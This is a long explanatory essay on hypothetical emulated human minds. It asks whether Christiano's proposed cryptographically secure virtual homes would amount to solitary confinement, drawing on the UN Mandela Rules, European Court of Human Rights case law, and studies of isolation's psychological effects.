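# Secure private homes for emulated people: isolation, privacy, protection and company

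## What a secure home is, and why it was compared to solitary confinement

An emulated person is a human mind that runs as software. A computer reproduces the workings of a particular brain closely enough that the program thinks and acts as that person would, usually inside a virtual environment that stands in for a body and its surroundings. No such person exists yet. If one did, the host, meaning whoever controlled the computer, could in principle read their thoughts, change what they see and feel, or start a second copy of them. One proposed defence against a hostile host is a secure home, a private virtual environment that its occupant controls and that the host can neither read nor alter. One reader of the original proposal objected that a person who has to retreat into such a home is in solitary confinement.

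### Emulated people

Emulation has a stricter meaning than simulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) calls a model a simulation if it gives the same outputs as its target for the same inputs, whatever goes on inside it. An emulation must produce those outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a mere simulation is a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may write convincingly in the diarist's voice, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely make up something plausible. An emulation would recall the actual memory, or report that there was none.

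The worry about solitary confinement depends on emulations being able to feel, or at least on a serious chance that they can, since nobody can wrong a program by leaving it alone if it feels nothing. Zanichelli and colleagues leave this philosophical question aside, but Holden Karnofsky takes it up in Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ*. He imagines his neurons being replaced one by one with electronic devices that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did, until his whole brain is electronic. The network then leaves his head and receives its signals from a computer. His behaviour stays the same throughout. He argues that if his experience had dimmed along the way, he would have noticed, and the noticing could have changed what he said, which the setup rules out. A critic can reply that this assumes the main point, that fading experience would have to show up in behaviour. Karnofsky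 expects his conclusion to be fairly common among philosophers of mind, though not universal.

As of late 2026, nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and the most advanced whole-brain work is on the fruit fly. On September 3, 2026, researchers published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which covers more than 166,000 neurons according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. A wiring map shows which neurons connect and at how many points, but not the strength or delay of each connection. This is one reason Mineault (2026) insists in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". In March, the startup Eon Systems had shown a virtual fly that walks, grooms and feeds under the control of a brain model. The company plans a mouse brain,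 with 70 million neurons, within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) points out that the fly's brain model took only the pattern of wiring and the number of contacts from a wiring map. Its builders predicted the rest with another model or set it to one value for the whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues found that no method has yet recorded every spike of nearly every neuron in any animal's brain. A human brain has about a million times as many neurons as a fly's, according to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*. One of that report's contributors, writing in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects a human emulation in the next few decades, and Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*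 gives a similar estimate. Karnofsky thinks it could come sooner than neuroscience alone would allow if advanced AI speeds up research.

### What a host could do

An emulated person is a file as well as a process, which gives a host options that no jailer has had. A biological prisoner has only one body, and what a jailer does to it can't be undone, but a host can copy an emulated person's file and run a thousand instances, each of whom believes, with equal reason, that they are the person. The host can also choose what each instance perceives, because every sight and sound reaches them through the host's machine. A message that appears to be from a spouse may come from the host, and the person may have no way to tell.

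Rewinding is perhaps the least familiar of these powers. The host saves the person's state, tries something, and if that fails, restores the saved state and tries something else. Suppose the host wants a password. The person refuses to give it to a stranger, so the host restores them and tries a forged message from their employer, then a forged emergency, then a sympathetic friend. The person can't learn from the earlier attempts because they don't remember them. An attacker could try a billion inputs this way. Caution offers only limited protection, because a person who would refuse in nearly every situation still reveals the password if the attacker finds one in which they let their guard down.

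“Lena”, a short story by qntm, is about where such powers might lead. *A Literary Analysis of “Lena” from an AI Perspective* (Mercator, 2023) describes it as written in the tone of a Wikipedia article. Its subject is the first brain scan, MMAcevedo, which becomes popular in 2031 and ends up overused and obsolete after the twenty-second century. Much of the story's force comes from describing a human mind in a flat tone, as if it were a piece of equipment with a service history.

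Legal rights could protect emulated people, but only where someone can enforce them. In the hopeful scenario of Cold Takes, emulated people have full legal rights from the start. Each begins with a prepaid contract that keeps them running for a normal human lifespan or longer. The server's owner may not significantly change their surroundings without consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to stop. The same piece also describes the opposite rule, under which whoever owns a server may run anything on it. People could then experiment on copies, force them to work, or publish them for anyone to abuse. The secure home is meant to protect a stolen copy on a machine in an unknown place, where no court can reach it.

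### Christiano's wish list

Paul Christiano, a researcher best known for work on AI alignment, published the proposal, *Secure homes for digital people*, in October 2021. "Digital person" is his term for an emulated person. He starts from the fear in "Lena" and asks whether someone could modify an emulated person's code so that the person keeps some control over their life even when an enemy holds the code.

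He begins by describing the virtual home he would want for himself. It is comfortable, and he controls every detail of it. When other people send him messages, he decides whether to hear them and how they appear, for instance as a figure in the room. He can visit virtual worlds on other people's servers, where someone else decides what he sees and feels, but even there he can limit his experiences and retreat home quickly. He has as much control as is feasible over his own mental state and simulated body, and nobody else can tamper with either. He can pause himself for as long as he likes, or permanently. The home is private and has plenty of storage that outsiders cannot alter, and he can use computers inside it to check signatures or hold encrypted conversations.

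A second group of wishes concerns what *Secure homes for digital people* calls the right to a single timeline. Nobody should be able to copy the occupant, or return him to an earlier state, without his permission. He should still be able to fork, which means authorising a second running copy of himself, though he could not oblige anyone to run it. Christiano treats these wishes separately because sealing the home does not secure them. An attacker who cannot read or edit the occupant can still save the whole home and replay it with different messages. Christiano concedes that without a single timeline, the occupant escapes the worst abuses but remains open to extreme manipulation.

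The construction relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a cryptographic method of scrambling a program so that it still runs while its inner workings stay hidden. The single timeline also needs equipment outside the home. The construction requires so much computing that Christiano expects most emulated people never to use it. But the home's furnishings could use terabytes of memory without adding much to the resources needed to run the person, so the occupant could live in what he calls "relative luxury".

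In the discussion under the post, Christiano described it as a fun cryptography problem and possible material for science fiction, not "Serious Business". He would most like emulated people to keep physical control of their own hardware, as people now control their bodies. Failing that, he guessed that most would live close together on shared infrastructure and rely on trust. So it would be unfair to read the wish list as a complete account of a good life. It is a specification for a puzzle about keeping an enemy out, which is why it lets the occupant veto incoming messages but doesn't entitle them to receive any, or oblige anyone to deliver the ones they send.

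### The objection

One reader first asked why anyone would agree to run on hardware they did not control. The reader then suggested that being forced to retreat entirely into one's home would itself count as horrible conditions, asking, "That's solitary confinement, no?"

Christiano answered that a home need not be lonely. Two people can each stay in their own home and hold a call that feels like sitting in the same room, talking or touching. They exchange only messages, which each home turns into a companion its occupant can see, hear and perhaps touch, on terms the occupant has set. The barrier between them fully prevents tampering, but they need never notice it.

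This seems right as a reply to the claim that a secure home is solitary confinement by its nature. Confinement is solitary because other people are absent. The UN's Nelson Mandela Rules, the international standard for the treatment of prisoners, define solitary confinement as 22 hours or more a day without meaningful human contact, regardless of the cell's size or comfort. An occupant who spends every evening with friends is not alone, even if they never go out.

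But the reader had asked about somebody who was forced to retreat, and a call helps that person much less. It travels over equipment that, in the case people worry about, belongs to the host. When the reader raised this, Christiano accepted that a captive would not get to talk to friends, but said they could pause or find something to do at home. Luxury does not help either, because a palace with a garden and an endless library can satisfy most of the wish list and still leave the person alone.

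### Privacy, protection and contact

The exchange concerns three goods that are easy to confuse. Privacy means that the host, and anyone else the occupant has not let in, cannot read the occupant's mind, surroundings or conversations. Protection means that nobody can alter the occupant's mind or surroundings, force experiences on them, or copy or rewind them without permission. Contact means that the occupant and other people can reach each other, with good reason on each side to believe the other is who they appear to be.

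A person can have privacy, protection or contact without the other two. Somebody who lives without encryption on a friendly host's server may have a crowded social life but no privacy. They may never come to harm, but only because the host behaves well. A perfectly sealed home gives its occupant privacy even if the host replays them a million times, so privacy does not bring full protection. Contact differs from both because it needs outsiders to act. Cryptography can stop a host from reading a message or changing it unnoticed, but it cannot make the host pass the message on or ensure that anybody is there to receive it.

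### Three kinds of home

In a connected home, the occupant can contact other people at will. Christiano had this arrangement in mind when he described the call. The occupant may go a week without speaking to anyone, as a biological person with a telephone may, but this counts as chosen solitude because they could have ended it at any moment.

A host can turn a connected home into a cut-off one by blocking every message in and out, without changing anything inside. An occupant who calls a friend and gets no answer may not know at first whether the friend is busy or the host has blocked the call. The objection is strongest in this case, which arises in the circumstances Christiano designed the home for. A host who wants to exploit a person but cannot read their code can still block their messages.

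An imposed home is a sealed environment in which someone else has placed an emulated person, for that person's safety or for other people's. A family might seal up a relative after thieves tried to steal their code, or a court might seal up someone who used their own copies to commit crimes. The home may or may not have a working line to the outside, and the occupant may control everything inside it, but they did not choose to be there. Unlike the hostile host who isolates someone in a cut-off home, and who is unlikely to care about any standard, the people who impose a home usually claim to be acting well, so it is reasonable to ask them for reasons, limits and a release date.

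### Subjective time

How bad any of this is depends partly on how long it lasts, which for an emulated person can be measured in clock time or subjective time. Clock time is the time that passes in the outside world, and subjective time is the time the person experiences. The two can differ because software can run at different speeds. The subjective length of a period is its clock length multiplied by the emulation's speed, where ordinary human speed is one.

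Suppose a host blocks all of Ana's messages for thirty days of clock time. If Ana runs at ordinary speed, she spends thirty days alone. At a tenth of that speed she experiences three days alone, and at ten times ordinary speed she experiences three hundred. If she pauses when the block begins and resumes when it ends, she experiences almost no time alone, although her friends still can't reach her for a month.

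Encryption slows the home because each moment of the occupant's experience then takes more computing. The host can also always run the home more slowly than the hardware allows, or move it to a faster machine. If the host has blocked the occupant's messages, the occupant has no outside clock to check against. Ana could count three hundred mornings in her garden without knowing whether her friends had been waiting for a month or for ten years.

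## Applying the legal test for solitary confinement

The UN General Assembly adopted the *United Nations Standard Minimum Rules for the Treatment of Prisoners* (2016), known as the Nelson Mandela Rules, in December 2015. The Rules set the threshold for solitary confinement at 22 hours a day without meaningful human contact. Under Rule 44, solitary confinement becomes prolonged once it lasts more than 15 consecutive days. The Rules ban both prolonged and indefinite solitary confinement. They allow shorter periods only in exceptional cases, as a last resort and for as short a time as possible. A competent authority must authorise the confinement, and it must be independently reviewed.

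None of this is binding law, as the Assembly stressed in its resolution, and states are free to adapt the Rules to their own legal systems. *Mapping Solitary Confinement* (Shalev, 2024) calls the Rules soft law, but also the most up-to-date and comprehensive expert opinion on good practice in prisons. They were written for prisoners, whether criminal or civil, convicted or awaiting trial. They do not cover a thief who runs a stolen copy of Ana, and they will not stop him.

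The definition can therefore serve only as a standard of comparison for emulated people. Borrowing it seems reasonable, because the Assembly recognized that thinking about prison standards is constantly developing and accepted departures from the text that further its purposes. But each part of the definition assumes a prisoner who has a body, is held in a cell and experiences time at the same rate as everyone else.

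### Confinement when the occupant holds the key

Suppose Ana can open her front door whenever she likes, but it leads only to a virtual world that the host controls. One could argue that, since nobody has locked her in, she is no more confined than someone who stays indoors during a storm.

A closer parallel exists in prisons, where people at risk from other inmates, such as informants and former police officers, often choose isolation for their own safety. Méndez (2011), writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on torture, still counts them as being in solitary confinement in his report *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment*. France once told European inspectors that 77 of its prisoners had been in solitary confinement for more than a year, most of them at their own request, according to the judgment in *Ramirez Sanchez v. France*, which the legal database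 BAILII reproduces.

A request of this kind shows little more than that the prisoner prefers isolation to the danger outside, and the same is true of Ana's key. Whether she is confined depends on whether she can leave without putting herself in the power of the person she is hiding from. She can if her door also opens onto a friend's server, and then she isn't confined even if she never goes there. If it opens only onto the host's server, she is confined in any sense that matters. If the host blocks all messages, the key is useless, because an emulated person visits another server by exchanging messages with it.

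Méndez defined solitary confinement as physical and social isolation in a cell for 22 to 24 hours a day, which is narrower than the later UN definition. Time spent outside a cell means little for an emulated person whose home contains a mountain range. The UN definition is easier to apply here because it depends on contact with other people.

### Whether a virtual meeting counts

The Rules do not explain what makes contact meaningful. The standard reading comes from Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre's *Essex Paper 3*, which records the conclusions of a group of experts. Contact has to be face to face, without physical barriers, and "direct rather than mediated". It has to be more than fleeting and allow for empathy. It cannot consist only of dealings that prison routine, a criminal investigation or medical need would require anyway. A guard delivering a meal to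 the cell door does not count, and neither do prisoners shouting to each other through the vents.

Taken literally, this test puts every emulated person in solitary confinement for life, because they have no physical faces and a computer produces everything they see and hear. Two friends who meet in a virtual café on a trusted server are exchanging data, and so are two friends on a call between secure homes. A test that puts them in the same class as a captive whose every message is blocked is useless. A host's lawyer could also use a literal reading to argue the opposite, by pointing out that no physical barrier stands between two figures in a virtual room, or between two people who exchange one line of text a week.

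The experts asked that the rule be read in good faith and in light of its purpose, which is to provide the stimulation people need for their well-being. They took this to require sustained social interaction and an empathetic exchange. On this reading, barriers and mediation are a problem because talking through a wall or a hatch cuts the conversation short, hides faces, prevents touch and leaves somebody else in charge. A virtual meeting need not do any of this. If Ana and her sister can see each other's expressions, interrupt each other, hold hands and stay as long as they like, it seems irrelevant that the meeting runs on a computer.

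This reading faces a serious objection. Rule 58 gives prisoners a right to communicate with family and friends, and it lists letters and "telecommunication, electronic, digital" means separately from visits. Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre likewise mention phone calls and emails among the ways to soften the effects of isolation. Apparently, neither the rule nor the two organisations treat a call as equal to a visit.

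But they were thinking of people whose bodies are somewhere else during the call. Emulated people always meet through the same medium, so a call has to be distinguished from a visit by what the meeting contains. Under Rule 5, which the Essex group used as a guide, prisons should minimise the differences between life inside and life at liberty. An occupant's meetings should therefore be compared with how free emulated people ordinarily meet. If free people meet in shared rooms where they can touch, an occupant who gets only text has something like a prisoner's letters. Whether a shared virtual room gives people what they need from company is an empirical question that the legal definition can't settle.

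Two further conditions apply to emulated people with little change. Contact can come from family, friends, other prisoners or staff, so a kind technician might provide it. An interrogator who calls for three hours a day to extract a password does not provide it, because those conversations are part of the investigation. The guidance also requires genuine dialogue, so conversations with a host impersonating Ana's sister do not count. If the host has been doing this all along, Ana could be in solitary confinement without knowing it.

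### Whose clock measures the fifteen days

The Rules did not need to specify whether the 15-day limit refers to subjective time or clock time, but for an emulated person the choice can change the result enormously. The clock time needed for 15 subjective days is 15 days, or 21,600 minutes, divided by the emulation's speed. At 1,000 times human speed, Ana passes the limit after 21.6 minutes of clock time. If the host waits for 15 days on the office calendar, she spends 15,000 subjective days alone, or about 41 years.

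The reason for the 15-day limit supports counting it in Ana's subjective time. Méndez, who proposed the limit before the UN adopted it, admitted that any such line is arbitrary. He chose 15 days because the literature he had surveyed suggested that some of the psychological harm can become irreversible after that long. An emulated brain changes in subjective time, so if the harm comes from the number of days spent alone, it should build up in subjective time too. The 22 hours should be counted the same way. Otherwise, a host could allow two hours of visits at the end of each calendar day and leave a fast occupant alone for subjective years in between.

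However, a limit on subjective time doesn't account for what happens outside while someone is isolated. Suppose the host runs Ana at a thousandth of human speed and isolates her for 14 subjective days. This is within the limit, but when she comes out, 38 years have passed and her parents are dead. Other parts of the Rules deal with losses of this sort. They forbid banning family contact as a disciplinary measure, allow restrictions on it only for a limited time, and require the prison to tell a prisoner at once when a close relative falls seriously ill or dies. Because these duties concern other people's lives, they have to be measured in those people's time. It would therefore be sensible to set both a subjective limit and a calendar limit, and to end the isolation when either runs out. The Rules give no figure for the calendar limit, but 15 days would be an obvious starting point.

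Speed also affects whether a working line provides any company. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective day lasts 86.4 seconds, and two subjective hours last 7.2 seconds. If a friend at ordinary speed takes five seconds to say something, Ana waits 83 subjective minutes. Even with her messages unblocked, she may have no meaningful contact unless somebody she knows runs at a similar speed or she slows down.

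Independent review has the same problem. In *Sekour v. France* (2026), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a French emergency procedure is in principle fast enough for challenging solitary confinement, because the judges must rule within 48 hours. At 1,000 times human speed, Ana would wait five and a half subjective years for the ruling. The authority would have to slow her down first for the review to be of any use to her.

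A host might also try to restart the count. The Essex group said that the ban covers periods of isolation in close succession, and that moving someone to another prison does not reset the limit. By analogy, moving Ana's file to another server should not reset it either. Nor should pausing her, because she does not experience the pause as an interruption.

Rewinding is harder to classify. The host could isolate Ana for 14 subjective days, restore her to the first morning and repeat this a hundred times, so that she never remembered more than a fortnight alone. If the limit exists only to prevent lasting damage, the host would arguably have respected it, because each restoration removes the damage along with the memory. But someone would still have lived through every fortnight, and Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre cite the Special Rapporteur's view that frequently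 renewed measures can amount to prolonged solitary confinement. On that principle, the fortnights should be added together.

### Depth, permeability and length

Two people who both meet the definition may live very differently. Shalev collected 57 country reports on solitary confinement and compared the practices they described on several measures. Depth is the degree of deprivation. In some countries isolated prisoners could keep nothing in their cells, while in others they could make the cell quite homely or continue to work. Permeability is how open the unit is to the outside world. Some prisons allowed daily phone calls, regular family visits and television, but others banned all outside contact, and a few withheld newspapers and calendars. Length ranged from a few days to no maximum. Breadth is the number of people held this way.

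Depth and permeability are more clearly separate in secure homes than in prisons. A prison that cuts off visits will often have bare cells as well. A secure home may have a library, a workshop and a garden but let nothing in from outside. It is then about as shallow as confinement can be, but completely impermeable. Pointing out that the home is comfortable therefore answers only a complaint about depth.

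Breadth matters more for emulated people than for anyone Shalev studied, because a host can make copies at will. A host that wanted 1,000 days of an isolated person's labour could run one copy for 1,000 days or 1,000 copies for a day each. A rule that limited only length would allow the second option, since no copy would come near the 15-day limit, so anyone who polices a host should count copies as well as days.

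### Total and relative isolation

European judges ask whether isolation is severe enough to be inhuman or degrading treatment, which Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights forbids. Unlike the UN rules, the Convention binds the states that have joined it. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on case-law of the Convention* (2025), solitary confinement does not in itself breach Article 3. Whether it does depends on the conditions, strictness, duration and purpose of the isolation, and on its effects on the person. Complete sensory isolation combined with total social isolation can destroy the personality, and no security reason can justify it. Anything less is relative isolation, which can be lawful but must not continue indefinitely.

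In *Ramirez Sanchez v. France* (2006, judgment on BAILII), the Court described eight years and two months of separation from other prisoners as "partial and relative" isolation. It found no violation of Article 3, though the length of time troubled it. The authorities considered the applicant one of the world's most dangerous terrorists. He had books, newspapers and a television, and could use an exercise yard for two hours a day and a fitness room for one. A doctor came twice a week and a priest once a month. His lawyers made more than 1,500 visits, over 640 of them by a lawyer who became his wife under Islamic law. The Court also found that France had wrongly left him without a way to challenge his isolation in court.

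Dissenting judges objected that the majority wrote as if isolation had an established scale of seriousness. In their opinion, available on the legal research site Lexploria, they pointed out that French law referred simply to solitary confinement. They had a point, as the Court has never said how many visits turn total isolation into relative isolation, but the distinction has lasted. In *Sekour*, a man convicted of a terrorism offence had been in solitary confinement repeatedly between 2016 and 2023. The Court found no violation, partly because he had not claimed complete sensory isolation or total social isolation, and partly because French law had given him a hearing, a lawyer, medical opinions and access to a judge.

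A cut-off home fits neither category well. Its occupant has total social isolation but no sensory isolation, since the home supplies any sight, sound or texture they ask for. The Court automatically condemns the two in combination. A host could therefore argue that the garden takes the case out of the worst category. Some of the case law would support this argument, as Méndez noted that the Court had thought a violation unlikely where material conditions were beyond reproach.

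Later judgments make this defence much weaker. In a 2023 case from Estonia, the European Court of Human Rights held that prolonged solitary confinement carries an inherent risk to anyone's mental health, whatever the material conditions. It found a violation after two prisoners were held in disciplinary isolation, one for 566 days and the other for 482. The closest precedents for a secure home are perhaps the two judgments about Abdullah Öcalan, who was the only inmate of an island prison. The Court found no violation in 2005, when he had been there for six years, but in 2014 it found that his regime had breached Article 3 for part of his detention. Its reasons included the long absence of a television and telephone calls, the trouble visitors had in reaching the island, and staff who spoke to him only as far as their work required. None of this amounted to sensory isolation. An occupant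 of a secure home who receives no visits, calls or news has less company than Öcalan had, even if the surroundings are pleasant.

The Court has also held that two prisoners who share a locked cell for years, without purposeful activity, adequate outdoor exercise or outside contact, can suffer effects similar to those of solitary confinement. A couple sealed into one secure home would probably fall outside the UN definition, because they have each other for company. In Europe, whoever sealed them in would still need a good justification for keeping them there.

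### Classifying the three homes

The table applies these tests to the connected, cut-off and imposed homes. It counts a full virtual meeting as meaningful contact and measures the occupant's days in subjective time. The imposed home has two columns because its occupant may or may not be able to reach other people.

| | Connected home | Cut-off home | Imposed home with a working line | Imposed home without a line |
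|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the occupant confined? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meaningful human contact | At will | None | Available | None |
| Depth of deprivation | Low | Low | Depends on who controls the interior | Depends on who controls the interior |
| Permeability | High | None | High | None |
| Who sets the length | Occupant | Host | Whoever imposed it | Whoever imposed it |
| European category | Not isolated | Total social isolation, no sensory isolation | Relative isolation at most | Total social isolation; sensory isolation depends on the interior |
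| Solitary confinement under the UN definition? | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The connected home does not meet the definition of solitary confinement, since its occupant is neither confined nor without company. This depends on a connection that carries more than text and on friends who run at a compatible speed. If either is missing, the occupant may have little real company despite the connection.

A cut-off home meets the definition of solitary confinement once the occupant has spent 22 hours of a subjective day without contact. It also falls under the absolute ban on indefinite solitary confinement long before the fifteenth day. Penal Reform International and the Essex Human Rights Centre explain that confinement is indefinite when the person does not know when it will end, and a captive whose messages have stopped is in that position from the first morning. The experts' list of prohibited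 purposes includes coercion and obtaining information, which are often what a hostile host wants. An occupant can avoid most of this by pausing, but that doesn't excuse the host.

Someone in an imposed home with a good line to friends and family has lost their liberty but is not in solitary confinement. They may still have a strong complaint about being detained. Without that line, the definition applies in full, even if the intentions are good. The Essex group held that the limits apply whatever the purpose of the isolation, and the European Court applies its own principles to prisoners whom the authorities isolate for their protection. A family or court that seals someone up without a line would therefore have to show that no milder measure would work, obtain proper authority, submit to independent review and give the occupant an end date no more than 15 subjective days away.

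## Judging how much harm isolation would do

The UN definition puts a cut-off home in the same class as a punishment cell, but it doesn't measure how badly the occupant would fare. Nobody has isolated an emulated person, so the evidence has to come from people with bodies, most of them prisoners. This evidence is hard to apply because a punishment cell hurts people in several ways at once. *The resource team*, a case study of a prison reform in Oregon, lists social isolation, enforced idleness and material deprivation. Isolated prisoners are also helpless, since guards decide when they eat, wash and go outside, and many prisoners don't know when they will get out.

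A secure home removes the bareness and most of the idleness of prison, and gives the occupant control of everything indoors. Ana might get through a year alone in her garden tolerably well if hunger, noise and boredom cause most of the harm in prison, but the garden won't help her much if the harm comes from the lack of other people.

### How much worse isolated prisoners fare

*Shedding Light on "the Hole"* (Luigi, Dellazizzo and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 13 studies of 382,440 prisoners in total, about 23% of whom had spent time in solitary confinement. Nearly all the prisoners (96%) were in the United States. Each study had a comparison group from the general prison population, so the results show what isolation adds to ordinary imprisonment. Because the review excluded studies in which prisoners had volunteered for isolation, its findings are more relevant to an occupant whose host has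 blocked all messages than to one who enjoys being alone.

Five of the studies, covering 4,517 people, measured symptoms on scales that the reviewers could combine. Isolated prisoners scored worse by a standardised mean difference of 0.45. This is the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary from person to person. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores in both groups follow a bell curve, the average isolated prisoner has worse symptoms than about 67% of the comparison group, and if one person is picked at random from each group, the isolated one will have the worse symptoms about 62 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. Many isolated prisoners therefore do no worse than people on the ordinary wings, though some may do terribly, which an average would not show.

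The difference was 0.41 for anxiety and depression, 0.38 for hostility and aggression, and 0.35 for psychotic symptoms. Some of this could arise because prisons are somewhat more likely to isolate people who are already ill. *Association between Mental Illness and Disciplinary Confinement* (2024), a review published in final form in PLOS One in 2025, found that the odds of being placed in disciplinary confinement were 1.23 times as high for prisoners with a mental disorder as for others. But when Luigi and colleagues removed the one study whose participants all had a known mental illness, the overall difference grew to 0.51. Known illness therefore can't explain the whole difference, though isolated prisoners may still differ from the rest in ways that no one recorded.

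The evidence on deaths comes from two studies that followed 243,050 people after their release. In the larger one, people who had been in solitary confinement died by suicide within a year at 1.78 times the rate of those who had not. The smaller one, from Denmark, found 2.34 times the rate of death from accidents, violence and self-harm within five years. When the reviewers pooled the two studies, the odds of dying from any cause were 1.52 times as high after solitary confinement, just short of statistical significance (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 2.39, where 1 means no difference). The interval is wide because there were only two studies and their estimates differed. The suicide figure deserves more attention than the pooled one because it comes from 229,274 people and is adjusted for their criminal records and mental health treatment. Some of the other deaths were overdoses and homicides,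 which have no obvious counterpart for someone living in a sealed home.

### Why the reviews disagree

Morgan, Gendreau and colleagues had earlier reached a much milder conclusion in *Quantitative syntheses of the effects of administrative segregation on inmates' well-being* (2016). Their two independent meta-analyses found harmful effects, with effect sizes between 0.06 and 0.55. Studies with stronger designs found considerably smaller effects than those with weaker ones. They tentatively suggested that segregation may do no more harm than routine imprisonment.

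The numbers conflict less than the conclusions do, since 0.45 lies inside the earlier range. Part of the remaining disagreement arises because the teams counted different kinds of isolation. Morgan and colleagues looked at administrative segregation, which prisons use to manage people they consider dangerous or disruptive, while Luigi and colleagues also included isolation for punishment and protection. Frost and Monteiro (2016) complain in *Administrative Segregation in U.S. Prisons* that researchers have seldom distinguished between these practices, and that prisons use a bewildering number of names for them.

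A bigger reason is a Colorado study that, according to Luigi and colleagues, supplied between 48% and 67% of the effect sizes for psychological symptoms in the earlier synthesis. In their own analysis, they gave it the same weight as the other studies and used only its first three months of data. Someone who trusts the Colorado study will think it should have counted for more, and will put the average harm lower.

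O'Keefe, Klebe and colleagues (2010) described that study in *One Year Longitudinal Study of the Psychological Effects of Administrative Segregation*. It covered 247 men, according to the National Institute of Justice's *Study Raises Questions About Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement* (2012). Those in segregation spent about 23 hours a day in single cells, for two years on average. The others were in the general prison population or in a prison for people with serious mental illness. A research assistant gave all the men written tests for depression, anxiety, psychosis and other problems roughly every three months for a year. Every group improved at first and then changed little, although the team had expected the segregated men to get worse. Segregated men with a mental illness did not decline faster than those without one.

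Haney (2018), in *The Psychological Effects of Solitary Confinement*, reviewed two recent studies that found no significant harm, called them "fundamentally flawed" and said everyone should disregard their results. Human Rights Watch (2011) pointed out that the Colorado researchers had excluded illiterate men, who may find it harder to fill the hours, and that the Colorado prison had a combination of features missing from the supermax prisons where experts had found psychological deterioration. Lead researcher Maureen O'Keefe replied in *Reflections on Colorado’s Administrative Segregation Study* (2017) that illiteracy and language barriers had excluded only 2% of the men, and that the tests must have been able to detect suffering because participants reported much more of it than the general public does. She conceded that good behaviour could earn segregated men a television and more family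 visits, and she advised against applying the results to harsher prisons.

The timing of the first test seems to me the weightiest problem, and O'Keefe's own figures show it.

O'Keefe reports that the men in segregation had already spent an average of 30 days there when they took their first test. The comparison prisoners had usually been in punitive isolation too, while they waited for a hearing. If isolation does its harm in the first few weeks and people then partly adapt, the study would have missed the harm and recorded the adaptation. The results fit this explanation about as well as they fit the claim that segregation is harmless. They count against the idea that everyone in isolation keeps getting worse over the months.

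The newest review, *Association between Mental Illness and Disciplinary Confinement*, covers five studies of harm, with 171,300 prisoners, but their data were too different to pool. The most striking result comes from New York's jails, where the odds of self-harm were about ten times higher for people exposed to disciplinary confinement. Some of them may have hurt themselves to get out, which would make self-harm a poor measure of symptoms, though still a worrying one. In a Louisiana survey, each 90-day stay raised the odds of later self-harm by only 3%. Luigi and colleagues could not study length of stay because too few studies reported it. None of these reviews therefore confirms that harm becomes lasting at 15 days, or at any other specific point.

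### Separating loneliness from bareness

Most prison studies record only whether someone was in solitary confinement, so they don't separate the effects of its different conditions. In *Solitary confinement and institutional harm*, Western, Simes and Bradner (2021) tried to do so. They interviewed 99 men in the solitary unit of a Pennsylvania prison and returned three months later, when most had gone back to the general population. They measured distress on a 13-item scale that included panic attacks, intrusive thoughts, anger and thoughts of suicide. They also asked about hunger, noise, bedding, books, visits, letters, family contact and trust.

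Distress was 0.42 standard deviations higher in solitary than in the general population, close to the pooled figure from Luigi and colleagues. The researchers found almost no relation between material deprivation and distress after adjusting for the other conditions they measured (0.07, not statistically significant). Men with little social contact scored 0.48 higher than the rest, and men who distrusted staff and other prisoners scored 0.41 higher. Adjusting for all these conditions reduced the gap between solitary and the general population to 0.17, too small to distinguish from chance in a sample of this size.

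This is the most direct evidence that bareness matters less than loneliness, but it is fragile. The analysis partly compares different men with one another, and a man who was already depressed might both receive fewer letters and report more distress. Western and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that compared each man with himself. Distress still fell by more than half a standard deviation when men left solitary, but changes in deprivation, contact and trust explained almost none of the fall (the figure for social contact was 0.001). With only 68 men and crude yes-or-no measures, this second analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Even so, the study supports the claim that leaving solitary brings relief much better than it supports any explanation of why.

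The interviews suggest two other causes, inactivity and degrading treatment. Sixty-seven of the 99 men talked about inactivity and lethargy, and many tried to sleep through the day. Forty-nine insisted that they were human beings or compared their treatment to that of animals. They described guards leading them in handcuffs to exercise in small wire cages, which several called dog kennels. A secure home has no cages or strip searches, and a host who can't reach inside can't humiliate the occupant in this way.

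One man, whom the researchers call Elijah, was in a position similar to Ana's. He had asked for protective custody after another prisoner punched him in the face. He felt safer there, but he also said he felt "abandoned and alone", even though he had requested the isolation himself.

The men were also less isolated than the word "solitary" suggests. About three quarters had some contact with their families, nearly four fifths had mail, and more than a quarter shared a cell. A person in a cut-off home has none of this contact, and no guards to talk to either. Prison studies may therefore underestimate the harm from loneliness, even if they overestimate other harms.

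### Comfortable rooms

Laboratory experiments can remove the hunger, noise and humiliation. *Acute isolation is associated with increased reward seeking and reward learning* (Tomova, Towner and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a secure home. The researchers put 40 teenagers, one at a time, in a room with an armchair, daylight, a stocked fridge, books, games and drawing materials. They could bring their own hobbies, and one brought a jewellery-making kit. They had volunteered, could message the researchers in an emergency, and knew they would be out within four hours. Each did this twice, once with no contact and once with phones and other devices.

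After three hours without contact, loneliness had risen by 1.04 standard deviations and boredom by 1.45. When people had devices, the rises were 0.63 and 0.65. These figures can't be compared directly with the 0.45 for prison segregation, because they measure changes in the same person's passing feelings over a few hours, while the 0.45 compares psychiatric symptoms between different groups of people.

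These teenagers were bored despite having plenty to do, so a well-stocked home may not solve the problem. Phones helped, but they supply both entertainment and company, and the experiment can't show which of the two made the difference. Positive mood fell by the same amount in both sessions, which suggests that staying in one room for hours was unpleasant in itself. A much larger home, such as one with a mountain range in it, might be less unpleasant. The teenagers' negative mood and craving for company did not rise measurably in either session.

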